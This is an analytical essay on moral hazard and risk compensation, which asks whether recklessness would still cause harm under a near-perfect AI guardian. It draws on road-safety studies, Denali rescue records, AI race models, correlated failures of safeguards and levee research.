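# Moral hazard under partial and near-perfect protection: would recklessness cost anything if a guardian could prevent every catastrophe?

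## Moral hazard, risk compensation and the idea of a guardian

People who believe that something will protect them from harm tend to take more risks. Economists study one form of this tendency as moral hazard, and road-safety researchers study a related form as risk compensation. Both usually count the extra risk-taking as a drawback of protection because it offsets some of the safety the protection was meant to provide.

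In an early example, Gibson and Crooks argued in 1938 that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer (quoted in Vrolix, 2006, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). Better brakes shorten the distance a car needs to stop, but the driver soon learns the new distance and leaves the same relative margin as before, so he drives faster or brakes later. The extra speed matters because the brakes can fail, or because they cannot save him from everything he might hit. If they always stopped the car in time, however he drove, the only effect of the extra speed would be a shorter trip.

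No real brake is like that, but some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined a protector that comes close, an AI so capable that it could prevent every catastrophe. The usual complaint about reckless drivers may not apply to the people it protects.

### Who pays, and how people respond

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or use more of a service, because someone else bears part of the cost. Lin (2013), in an article on climate engineering, gives the example of a shopkeeper with theft insurance who leaves his doors unlocked when he steps into the back office. The insurer will pay for much of what a thief takes, so the shopkeeper has less reason to lock them.

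The phrase "moral hazard" comes from the nineteenth-century insurance trade, where its meaning was loose from the start. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, quote a commentator of 1885 who found in it "rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception". Some insurers used it for customers who destroyed their own property to collect the money, others for customers who were careless or of bad character. Economists later settled on using it for undetected changes in behaviour that insurance causes or makes worse. An owner who decides against an expensive fire-protection system because his building is insured fits that definition, even if he would never burn the building down.

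The "moral" in "moral hazard" is misleading. In 1968 the economist Mark Pauly argued that people who seek more medical care once they are insured are behaving rationally, since the cost of each person's extra care falls on everyone else who bought the policy. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes this as a reply to Kenneth Arrow, who had asked why markets did not offer complete medical insurance. Pauly answered that complete insurance may not be worth having if it changes how much care people demand, and Arrow conceded the point.

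In health insurance, the term covers two different kinds of behaviour, which Einav and Finkelstein (2017) separate by timing in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*. Before any illness, insured people might exercise less, smoke more and eat less healthily. After they fall ill, they may use more treatment because they pay less for it. Nearly all the empirical work concerns the use of treatment. Einav and Finkelstein suggest this is because the medical bill is probably not the worst part of being sick, since even a fully insured person still suffers the heart attack.

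Insurers respond to moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer. In the stylised American contract that Einav and Finkelstein describe, the patient pays the whole of the first $500 of a year's care, then 10% of each further dollar, and nothing more once her own payments reach $3,500. The contract protects her best against the largest bills, but she still has to pay towards the smaller ones. Economists regard this as a compromise between sparing people risk and giving them a reason to hold back. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) observe that people with complete insurance have no incentive to avoid the accident. On this view, partial protection is often a deliberate choice, made because somebody has to pay for the accidents.

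Risk compensation needs no such payer. It is a change towards riskier behaviour in response to protection that people believe they have. Hedlund, in a lecture to injury-prevention specialists, described it as the hypothesis that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. For example, a driver fits studded tyres for the winter and then takes an icy bend faster. He uses some of the extra grip to arrive earlier, though he would still bear the damage to his car and any injury to himself if he slid into a ditch.

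Lin distinguishes moral hazard from risk compensation by the number of parties involved. Moral hazard involves two parties whose interests partly diverge, such as an insurer and the insured, or a government and a bank that is too big to fail. The party that pays can therefore monitor the other or change the terms. Risk compensation can involve just one person. A hermit with good boots may walk on more dangerous ice because of them, but he cannot shift the harm from a fall to anyone else. The two ideas overlap in practice, since a motorist may have both insurance and good tyres. Lin treats both moral hazard and risk compensation as rational responses to reduced risk.

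### Believed and actual protection

The driver in Gibson and Crooks's example has to learn what his new brakes can do before he drives any differently. People act on the protection they believe they have, which may differ from the actual protection that affects how much harm occurs.

*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter of the book *Traffic Safety and the Driver*, gives the side-guard beams inside car doors as an example of a safety measure that most road users do not know about. Drivers can hardly react to a steel bar they do not know about, so the safety gain should be very close to what engineers calculate by assuming that nobody changes their behaviour.

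Painted pedestrian crossings show the opposite error, in which people believe they are protected when they are not. The same chapter describes a five-year comparison of 400 painted crosswalks with 400 unpainted ones. Vehicles hit 177 pedestrians in the painted crosswalks and 31 in the unpainted ones. Part of the gap arose because more people used the painted crosswalks, but casualties per user were still about twice as high there. This is probably because the paint made pedestrians feel safer while approaching drivers took no more care than before.

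People can also overestimate the danger they are in. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, road deaths and injuries immediately fell sharply. According to the usual interpretation, which Vrolix reports, drivers found the change alarming and drove very carefully until they got used to it. Within about a year, accident rates had returned to their earlier level.

Medical researchers run into the same distinction when they design trials. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) discusses drugs that people take in advance to avoid HIV infection. In a placebo-controlled trial, neither group knows who has the real drug, so the two groups should behave alike. This makes the design good for testing whether the drug works, but it can't show whether protection makes people less careful, because the groups differ in actual protection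 and not systematically in what they believe. One team tried to get round this by sorting participants by what they thought they were taking. The 553 who believed they had the drug did not increase their risky behaviour relative to the 223 who believed they had the placebo. This is fairly weak evidence, since most participants would not guess and nobody yet knew how effective the drug was.

Changing people's beliefs does not always change their conduct either. In the randomised trial *Does receiving a SARS-CoV-2 antibody test result change COVID-19 protective behaviors?*, some students got their antibody results immediately and others got them later. Getting the results changed what students knew without changing their immunity. Students who got their results early reported no more risk-taking than those who waited, as measured by mask-wearing, distancing, attending social events and staying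 home. A positive result made no difference.

Belief looks necessary for risk compensation but not sufficient. Vrolix reports four conditions from Hedlund: people must notice the safety measure, it must affect them (for instance by making a task easier or making them feel safer), they must have some motive to behave differently, and they must be free to do so. These conditions help to explain why Vrolix finds more compensation for antilock brakes than for airbags, since drivers feel the brakes working every day but get no feedback from an airbag until they crash. How large the response usually is, and whether it can cancel the benefit, are separate questions that require arithmetic and evidence.

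### Four features of a protector

Brakes, insurers, door beams and hypothetical superintelligences can all give incomplete protection. Four features describe most of the differences in how they fall short.

Reliability is how often the protector works when someone needs it. The failure rate, written *q*, is the share of would-be harms that the protector does not stop. A perfect protector has *q* = 0, while a near-perfect one has a *q* just above zero. This difference matters a lot because people may respond to a tiny *q* by taking many more risks.

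Coverage means which harms a protection guards against and which people it protects. A seat belt protects the driver but not a nearby cyclist, so if a belted driver speeds up, part of the added danger falls on someone the belt never protected. A similar worry about AI is that a fix may work but protect the wrong thing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on responsible AI, compares fixes that make a single component more robust to making a car better at surviving a collision at the expense of its passengers.

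Capacity is how much harm the protector can stop before its means run out. A fire brigade with three engines might put out every fire it attends but have nothing to send to a fourth fire while all three are in use. Someone who had only seen it handle one fire at a time would call it perfect. Capacity differs from reliability in that recklessness uses it up. The more fires people start, the sooner the brigade runs out of engines.

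The last feature is whether the protector prevents losses or compensates for them. A sprinkler stops the fire, while an insurer pays for the building after it has burnt. This difference affects how people behave as well as how much harm occurs. Lin points out that moral hazard depends on the insured person seeing money as an adequate replacement for what he might lose, and money replaces a stolen till much better than it replaces a leg. People with generous car insurance still have a strong reason not to crash, because they could be injured.

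A protector that prevents a crash gives people a stronger motive to be careless than one that compensates them afterwards, because it takes away more of their reason to be careful. But it also removes the loss that care was supposed to avoid, which compensation does not. Most economic writing on moral hazard concerns compensation, where carelessness still causes damage and somebody pays for it, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to a protector that prevents the damage.

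### The superintelligent guardian

A guardian here is an agent that prevents harm to people who do not control it. Parents are guardians of small children, and believers have often thought of God as one. The modern version is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking. The physicist Max Tegmark described several such AIs in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the book's twelve possible futures for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies. Two of the twelve include a guardian in the full sense.

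In one of Tegmark's scenarios, the "protector god", an essentially all-knowing and all-powerful AI maximises human happiness but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny. It hides well enough that many humans doubt it exists. In another, the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good.

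The two differ most in what people believe. A well-hidden guardian resembles the beam in the car door. It changes how much harm occurs without giving anyone a reason to behave differently, so in principle it could protect people who stay as careful as before. That care might not last. Gibson and Crooks's driver learns what his brakes can do by using them, and people who see that bridges never collapse and epidemics always fizzle out might come to expect safety without ever seeing the guardian. Hiding would presumably also limit what the guardian can prevent, since there may be disasters that the AI could stop only by revealing itself.

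The benevolent dictator protects its subjects openly, so they could respond to the protection, but the strict rules may leave them little room to do so. Hedlund's condition about freedom applies here, because people whose behaviour is tightly controlled cannot compensate much.

Each scenario therefore contains something that limits recklessness, ignorance in one and rules in the other. The harder case, between these two, is a guardian that everyone knows about, that prevents losses instead of paying for them, and that otherwise lets people do as they please. Moral hazard could arise even if this guardian had no contract with anyone. Arnott and Stiglitz, in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, define moral hazard broadly enough to include implicit insurance, and Lin's examples include banks that take excessive risks because they expect a rescue. But if rescues placed no burden on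 the guardian or anyone else, reckless people would not be shifting losses onto others. Their behavior would be closer to risk compensation, with people taking more risks because they were protected, but never reducing the protection available.

This suggests a two-part answer to the puzzle about the brakes. The first part is that recklessness does harm only where protection is imperfect, meaning that the protector sometimes fails, leaves out some people or some harms, runs short, or pays for losses it has not prevented. If protection had none of these defects, the fast driver would endanger nobody, including himself.

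The other part concerns any drawbacks of recklessness that would remain under a perfect guardian. If the guardian let no harm through, these would have to be effects on the people themselves. They might lose skills they no longer needed. Their characters might suffer in a world where courage and care made no difference to what happened, a possibility that the philosopher of religion John Hick took seriously when he imagined a world without danger. They might also lose their independence, because their safety would depend on a power they could neither check nor replace.

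## How total harm changes as protection gets stronger

A guardian that stops 99 out of every 100 disasters may not reduce total harm, because people who know about it may start more disasters than they otherwise would. If they start a hundred times as many, the one in a hundred that gets through will add up to as much harm as all the disasters did before.

### The harm formula

The calculation combines the guardian's failure rate, *q*, with two other quantities. Exposure, *r*, is the amount of dangerous activity people undertake. It depends on *q*, or strictly on what people believe *q* to be, and the calculation assumes that they believe the truth. *L* is the loss from each event that gets through. Total harm is

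*H* = *q* × *r*(*q*) × *L*

This is an average, so one failure that harms a thousand people at once counts the same as a thousand failures that harm one person each.

Suppose the guardian improves and its failure rate falls from *q*₁ to *q*₂, while the loss per event stays the same. Harm rises only if

*r*₂ / *r*₁ > *q*₁ / *q*₂

Total harm rises only if exposure grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks by. If the failure rate halves, people must more than double their dangerous activity for total harm to rise. If it falls by 90%, they must do more than ten times as much.

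For small improvements in protection, economists would express this as an elasticity, here the percentage by which exposure grows when the failure rate falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.3, a 1% fall in the failure rate cuts harm by about 0.7%, because the extra risk-taking cancels three-tenths of the benefit. At an elasticity of 1, harm stays about the same, and above 1 it rises.

The economist David Henderson makes a similar comparison in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. People buy more of something when its price falls, but they spend more on it in total only if their demand is elastic. Henderson calls this an imperfect analogy, though it fits the formula closely. The expected harm from a dangerous act, *q* × *L*, corresponds to the price, and *r* to the quantity bought, so total harm corresponds to total spending. Evidence that people take more risks under protection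 therefore doesn't show whether they come to more harm, because that depends on how many more risks they take.

Exposure can grow because the same people behave more dangerously or because more people take part. Deaths per mile or per climb can fall while total deaths rise, so these rates don't reflect all of the growth in exposure.

### A worked example

Suppose exposure follows the rule *r* = *q*^(−1.5), up to a ceiling of 100 times its unprotected level, and every loss has size 1. Under this rule, people do eight times as many dangerous things when the failure rate falls to a quarter. The table compares this with two milder responses, which replace 1.5 with 1 and 0.5 and keep the same ceiling.

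| Failure rate *q* | Exposure, exponent 1.5 | Harm, exponent 1.5 | Harm, exponent 1 | Harm, exponent 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no guardian) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.046 | 100 (ceiling) | 4.6 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

With the strong response, a guardian that stops three-quarters of all disasters doubles the harm. Harm keeps rising as protection improves, until the failure rate falls to about 0.046, where harm peaks at about 4.6 times its level with no guardian. At that point people cannot become any more reckless, so harm then falls in proportion to the failure rate. A guardian that stops 99% of disasters only brings harm back to its level with no guardian, and one that stops 99.9% brings it down to a tenth of that.

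With an exponent of 1, people take just enough extra risk to cancel each improvement in protection. Harm stays at 1 until exposure reaches its ceiling at a failure rate of 0.01, then falls. With an exponent of 0.5, harm falls with every improvement, even though people take ten times as many risks by the time the guardian stops 99% of disasters.

The break-even point for the strong response depends only on the ceiling. Once people are as reckless as they can be, harm equals 100 × *q*, which falls below 1 when *q* falls below one in a hundred. If the ceiling were 10,000, the guardian would have to fail less than once in 10,000 times. The exponent affects how high harm rises before that point. For a ceiling *C* and an exponent *a* greater than 1, the peak is *C*^(1 − 1/*a*), so raising the exponent from 1.5 to 3 would raise the peak from 4.6 to about 22.

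### Why a perfect guardian differs from a nearly perfect one

If *q* is exactly zero, harm is zero too, however much dangerous activity goes on, because zero times any finite amount is zero. Harm also approaches zero as *q* does if exposure and stakes both have ceilings, because harm can then never exceed *q* × *R* × *M*, where *R* is the ceiling on exposure and *M* is the ceiling on any single loss.

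Without the ceiling on exposure, the strong response in the example gives *H* = *q*^(−0.5). Harm is then 10 when the guardian fails once in a hundred times and 1,000 when it fails once in a million. It grows without limit as the failure rate approaches zero, but it is zero if the guardian never fails. A proof that recklessness is harmless under a perfect guardian would therefore not show that it is nearly harmless under a nearly perfect one.

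Higher stakes can raise total harm just as greater exposure can. People who feel safe might try things that would do more damage if they went wrong, such as testing a dangerous technology on a whole continent instead of in one town. If exposure grows as *q*^(−*a*) and the loss per event grows as *q*^(−*b*), harm is *q*^(1 − *a* − *b*), which rises with better protection whenever *a* and *b* add up to more than 1. Harm can therefore rise even when neither increase would be enough on its own. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.75, a guardian that fails once in 10,000 times (*q* = 1/10,000) leaves people with ten times the harm they had without protection.

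Real exposure has limits, since nobody can drive for more than 24 hours a day, and so do real losses, since each person can die only once. A sufficiently good guardian would therefore reduce total harm. How good it has to be depends on how high those limits are. A failure rate low enough to count as near-perfect for motorists might be far too high for people whose experiments could each kill a million others.

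### Rescue on Mount McKinley

Clark and Lee (1997), in *Too Safe to Be Safe*, applied this kind of reasoning to mountain rescue on Mount McKinley (Denali) in Alaska. They adapted the Laffer curve, which plots a government's tax revenue against its tax rate. Revenue is the rate multiplied by the amount of taxed activity, so a cut in the rate can raise revenue if activity grows enough. The "rescue Laffer curve" replaces the tax rate with the chance of dying on a climb, and revenue with total deaths.

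Justin Ross summarises their finding in a comment quoted in the blog post *How Will Mountain Climbers Adapt to Climate Change?* (2012). Public rescue lowered each climber's chance of dying, but so many more climbers came that total deaths rose. In the formula, this means the elasticity was above 1.

Clark and Lee distinguish a short-run curve from a long-run one because the elasticities differ. Few people can prepare for an Alaskan expedition within months of hearing about a new rescue service, so at first the service should mostly save lives. Over the following years, more people can take up the sport or choose a harder mountain. The delay may also help explain why Clark and Lee think governments struggle to abandon a failing rescue policy. If rescue ended, climbers who were already committed would lose their protection at once, but the number of climbers would fall only later.

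The mountain's records fit some of this. The National Park Service's *Annual Mountaineering Summaries* list 362 registered climbers in 1975 and a record 1,009 in 1989. The Straight Dope's *Why should taxpayers pick up the tab*, a question-and-answer column, dates routine helicopter rescue to around 1976 and says that deaths more than doubled over the next decade. It also says that the number of people attempting the summit rose by 1,500% in that decade, which is very hard to reconcile with the Park Service's counts. The actual number less than tripled between 1975 and 1989. Even that increase does not show that rescue attracted the climbers, because mountaineering could have become more popular anyway.

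Later events, as protection got stronger, are much less favourable to the theory. In 1991 the Army's helicopters were unavailable, so the National Park Service hired its own high-altitude helicopter, which flew five major rescue missions that year and landed four times at 19,500 feet during one of them. In 1995 the park introduced a registration system and a fee of $150 per climber. According to National Parks Traveler (2011), the money helped pay for ranger camps on the mountain and a programme teaching climbers about its dangers.

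The number of climbers levelled off, when it should have kept growing if the long-run response had still been at work. Sports Illustrated's *Fatal Attraction* (1996) gives 1,220 climbers for 1995. The National Park Service later described numbers since 2002 as essentially flat, and the count for 2026 was 976. Price is unlikely to explain the levelling off, since climbers' fees covered only 17% of the mountaineering programme's cost.

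Deaths on Denali fell after the registration system began. McIntosh, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Mountaineering fatalities on Denali*, report a 53% drop. They found 96 deaths in the historical records between 1903 and the end of the 2006 season, or 3.08 per 1,000 summit attempts. Sports Illustrated had counted 86 deaths by June 1996. If the two counts used the same definition, only about ten people died in the following ten and a half seasons, or roughly one for every thousand climbers.

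Helicopters alone do not explain the drop. McIntosh and colleagues connect it with registration, while National Parks Traveler attributes it to the education programme, which was introduced as part of the same changes. Hearing a ranger describe last year's accidents gives climbers a reason to be more careful, whereas the availability of helicopter rescue gives them a reason to be less so. The Denali record therefore shows that total deaths can fall while protection gets stronger, but not how large the response to rescue alone would have been.

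The yearly numbers are too small to conclude much from one season. KTNA's *Denali climbing season ends* (2018) reported no deaths among just over 1,100 climbers in 2018. Oken's *2026 Season Wrap-Up* (2026) gives preliminary figures of five deaths, including one climbing ranger, and 28 helicopter rescues for the 2026 season. Rescue on the mountain is still far from near-perfect. In May 2024 three exhausted climbers called for help from the summit ridge, but high winds and poor visibility ruled out a rescue, and rangers could only encourage them to climb down. One of the three died, the National Park Service reports.

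There is also little sign that rescue drew many novices to the mountain. The Straight Dope cites a review of 18 years of McKinley rescues that attributed only 9 of 261 to inexperience. Experienced climbers can be reckless too, so this is only partial evidence. Elliott reported for the Associated Press, in *Rescue fees for climbers challenged by study*, that an American Alpine Club study found climbing deaths and injuries were falling nationwide while the number of climbers rose. The club planned to use the study to lobby against rescue charges, so it had an interest in the result.

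Clark and Lee may have been right about the 1970s and 1980s. Their mechanism depends on a supply of new climbers who would come if the mountain were safer, and by the time Clark and Lee published, that supply seems to have been running out.

### When the risk-takers are competitors

Better protection can change the behavior of companies that develop AI more than that of climbers on McKinley, because the companies gain from beating their rivals, while a climber gains little from being faster than the next party. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance tradeoff model to describe this situation, and the group Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive web app.

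In the model, each company chooses how capable and how safe to make its system. Each level of safety limits how well the system can perform, and accepting more risk raises that limit, so a company that takes the risk and avoids a disaster ends up with a better product. If researchers found a cheap way to make many AI systems act according to human values, and everyone learned about it, a company could build the system it had already planned, which would now be safer, or use the breakthrough to build something more capable at the risk it accepted before. Its rivals would have the same choice, so a company that stayed cautious might lose. Modeling Cooperation notes that this competition can wipe out the safety gain completely.

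The model also has something like the ceiling in the worked example, a "performance boundary" beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that have not reached the boundary can still turn extra safety into extra performance. Companies at the boundary cannot, so any safety improvement goes entirely into lowering risk. A series of small safety insights may therefore start to raise total safety only once alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary.

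Safety research may do the most good when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already building the most capable systems they can. Somewhat careful companies have been holding back, and a small safety improvement gives them a reason to build more capable systems.

In the model, a breakthrough can even increase total risk, but only under two restrictive assumptions, one about how the improvement scales to more capable systems and one about how the contest picks its winner. The model's presenters call this result "highly unlikely to apply in practice". They add that a safety insight might encourage researchers to develop technologies that push the boundary outwards, which points towards more risk. Companies would then respond even at the boundary, though probably less than they would far from it.

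Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, get a similar rise and fall but start from the price of computing power. They model developers who each buy computing power and divide it between performance, which raises a developer's chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. They then calculate the equilibrium, a set of choices where no developer would gain by changing only its own.

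Cheaper computing makes identical developers safer only if the direct gain in safety outweighs the safety lost to higher performance. Let α be the elasticity of safety with respect to the computing used for it, β the corresponding elasticity for performance, and θ the strength with which extra performance reduces safety. If a developer increases both uses of computing by a factor *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). Safety therefore improves if α is greater than θβ and worsens if α is smaller. As with the failure rate and exposure, the outcome depends on which of two opposing effects grows faster.

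Jensen and colleagues also consider a subsidy for just one developer. In their typical scenario, a modest subsidy lowers overall safety, unless performance does little to undermine safety. A very large subsidy drives the probability of a disaster towards zero, because rivals are practically unable to compete and the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing power on safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls as the subsidy grows, much like harm in the worked example. But it falls here because the winner no longer has a reason to be reckless, whereas in the example people have no further ways to be reckless.

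Both models show what could happen under stated assumptions, but neither estimates how strongly real AI companies respond to safety improvements. The best measurements of this kind of response come from road safety research.

### How large the response is in practice

The most famous estimate of how much riskier behavior offsets protection, and one of the largest, comes from the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). In the mid to late 1960s the American government began to require safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb crash energy. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman argued that these studies had ignored how drivers respond, and that the response had cancelled practically the whole benefit. The finding he stated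 most confidently, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

By the engineers' estimate, the devices cut the failure rate in the formula by a sixth. Drivers would have had to become 20% more dangerous to cancel that out. This is a fairly small change, and it is not absurd to think it could happen. For evidence, Peltzman related the trend in published death figures to economic and other variables. He found that some car occupants' lives were saved, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents increased.

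Seat belts protect people in cars but do nothing for pedestrians. Suppose they halve the danger to occupants, but drivers become 10% more reckless. Occupants' deaths fall by 45%, while pedestrians' deaths rise by 10%. Total deaths can fall even though people without the protection are worse off. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) is more cautious than Peltzman's other work that year. It describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", which is a much weaker claim than that riskier driving cancels the whole safety benefit.

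Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, examined the assumptions, model and data and judged Peltzman's conclusions unwarranted. A larger study, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), used detailed data on 236,000 vehicles in crashes between 1975 and 1978. After controlling for vehicle type and age, it associated the federal standards with some 37,000 fewer deaths. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. Those collisions should have become more common if drivers had been offsetting their extra protection by driving more dangerously.

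Economists who reused Peltzman's method got different results. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensating behaviour in time-series data, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic Peltzman model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Peltzman's original finding of complete offset should not carry much weight, since the same method can also give partial offset or almost none, depending on the data and the details.

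Seat-belt laws allow a more direct test, because researchers can watch how people drive. When Newfoundland began to enforce a belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, while in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, it hardly changed. Researchers measured drivers' speed, how closely they followed other cars, whether they stopped at amber lights and how they turned across oncoming traffic. Behaviour changed similarly in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways after the law, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. A comprehensive American study from 2003 also found no significant effect of belt use on driving behaviour and concluded that belt laws reduce deaths. Another American study, covering 1985 to 2002, found that higher belt use was associated with fewer pedestrian deaths.

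One exception is a Munich taxi fleet in which some cabs had antilock brakes and the rest, otherwise identical, had ordinary ones. Over three years the cabs with antilock brakes crashed at least as often as the others, apparently because their drivers took more risks. This is close to full offset, and it fits Vrolix's finding that drivers compensate more for antilock brakes than for airbags. Skydiving may be another exception. Its equipment has become much more reliable, but the death rate per participant has stayed roughly constant, largely because skydivers took up faster parachutes that are harder to land. Skydivers may be unusually willing to trade safety for excitement.

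Gerald Wilde developed a general theory from cases like these in 1982. According to his hypothesis of risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain or lose by behaving dangerously or safely. If a road feels safer than their target, people drive less carefully until the risk returns to that level, and if it feels more dangerous, they take more care. Wilde's examples included Sweden's short-lived drop in road deaths in 1967.

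The strict form of this idea corresponds to the exponent of 1 in the table. Harm stays constant however good the protection gets, until people can no longer become more reckless. Safety devices would then be useless in the long run, and the way to reduce accidents would be to change what people want, for instance by rewarding those who avoid crashes. One driving-simulator experiment gave this idea some support. Higher speed limits and lower fines made people drive faster but did not change how often they crashed, while a higher cost of accidents reduced crashes without changing speed.

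The long-run record is hard to reconcile with the strict version of Wilde's theory. American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the start of regulation in the 1960s and 2012, and vehicle safety standards accounted for most of the reduction. A defender of Wilde could reply that the target level of risk also fell over those decades, but if the target can move whenever deaths do, the theory predicts little.

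Full offset therefore looks rare. Researchers have found some risk compensation in many settings, but it generally cancels less than half of the direct benefit. For a small improvement in protection, the share cancelled equals the elasticity, so a typical elasticity would be below 0.5. Most safety measures would then do better than the table's last column, where harm falls the whole way.

Short studies could understate the response, as Clark and Lee's distinction between the short run and the long run suggests. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* raises the concern that earlier studies of this system, which helps drivers avoid skids, may have overestimated its benefits because they had not considered how drivers adapt to it over long periods.

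Extrapolation is a bigger difficulty for the argument about guardians. Road-safety measures typically reduce danger by a modest percentage, while a near-perfect guardian would reduce it a thousandfold or more. Nobody has shown that the elasticity would stay at 0.5 over that range. If it did, then at a failure rate of one in a thousand, people would take about 32 times as many risks and suffer about 3% of the original harm. But people who respond a little to a slightly safer car might respond very differently if they believed a crash could not hurt them.

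American stock-car racing is a small example of near-perfect protection. A 2010 study by Pope and Tollison, which Econlib quotes, found that compulsory head-and-neck restraints had almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers. Drivers took more risks, had more accidents per race and wrecked more cars. But the number of cars and laps in a race limited how many extra crashes could happen, and so few crashes could still seriously injure anyone that the extra ones did not bring the injuries back.

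## Protection that can run out or fail all at once

Each stock-car driver wears his own head-and-neck restraint, so if one breaks, only that driver is in danger. If a single guardian protected everybody, one failure could expose everybody on the same day. The harm formula cannot show this difference because it only counts average losses.

### A thousand small failures or one large one

In one hypothetical arrangement, 1,000 towns each have their own protector. Each protector fails once in 1,000 years on average, independently of the others, and its failure destroys its town. In a second arrangement, one guardian protects all the towns. It fails just as often, but its failure destroys them all together. In any year that begins with all the towns standing, the expected loss is one town under either arrangement.

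| | 1,000 separate protectors | One shared guardian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss in a year | 1 town | 1 town |
| Chance of a year without any loss | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of losing ten or more towns in a year | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 in the same year, at some point in a century | practically zero | 9.5% |

The two arrangements differ most in what happens after a failure. When a separate protector fails, the other 999 towns can send food and builders to the one that fell. A common failure removes every town's protection at once, so nobody is left to send help. The long-run averages match only if someone always rebuilds, and after a common failure there may be no one to do it. Any survivors might also have lost the skills they needed to manage without a guardian.

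After 50 years, there is a 95% chance that the shared guardian would never have failed, while the separate protectors would have lost about 50 towns. People who judged protection by experience would probably trust the shared guardian more and take more risks under it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyzes how AI might contribute to human extinction or permanent collapse. It treats the initial failure, its spread, the failure of protective barriers and the loss of realistic ways to recover as separate things to explain. A guardian's failure rate measures only how often its protection fails. Two guardians with the same rate could differ greatly in how far the damage spreads and whether anyone can repair it.

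### Backups with the same weakness

Engineers often use several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail together. They call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten AI safeguards, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If all ten always failed in the same conditions, they would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

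Real safeguards probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that once in 1,000 cases something disables all ten at once, and that their failures are otherwise independent. The overall failure rate is then just over one in 1,000, about ten million times higher than with full independence. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, however good it was otherwise, but a crude one that failed 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would cut the failure rate by 70%. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with the rest.

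Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems, which means making their behaviour safe and consistent with human intentions, against seven conditions under which the techniques might fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in what AI can do and developers' unwillingness to make the sacrifices safety requires. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the techniques could fail under the same conditions, although they also find notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical, so they give reasons to expect overlap but don't measure it.

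If a single superintelligent AI guardian designed or ran all the backups, a flaw in its aims could affect every one of them.

### Levees and the towns behind them

Levees, the banks that keep rivers off low-lying land, are a well-studied example of protection that can fail for everyone at once. A levee can stop every flood up to its own height, but higher water may flood everyone behind it.

People build on land because a levee protects it, so they have more to lose when a flood gets through. Researchers call this the levee effect or the safe-development paradox. *Sociohydrology*, a review of how societies and water systems affect each other, credits the geographer Gilbert White with identifying the problem in the 1940s, when he criticised America's heavy reliance on flood-protection structures. In New Orleans, the authorities raised levees over many decades to protect a growing city, and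 the higher levees encouraged more growth. Similarly, a reservoir relieves ordinary droughts, but if people come to rely on the extra water, a drought long enough to empty it can hurt them more.

*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* describes an especially grim case from the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh. Engineers built new levees there in 1964, and many people moved into the protected area. In November 1970, a tropical cyclone drove water over the levees, and the flooding killed about 6,000 people. Some of them would presumably have died even if the levees had never been built, but those who had moved there because of the levees were exposed to the flood partly as a result.

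*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) provides better evidence on how much people build. It compares U.S. housing development before and after levee construction with development in places that had no levee. New levees raised the rate at which new homes were built by more than 50%. The effect weakened over time but lasted for decades.

Ding, Lin and colleagues report similar evidence in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, which covers thousands of American levee systems and about 70 years of land-use records. Urban growth sped up more on land behind levees than in the surrounding counties. The pattern was far from universal, and in some counties growth slowed after the levee went up. They also think regulation may have gradually reversed the effect. If so, governments can keep much of the protection while limiting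 development behind the levees.

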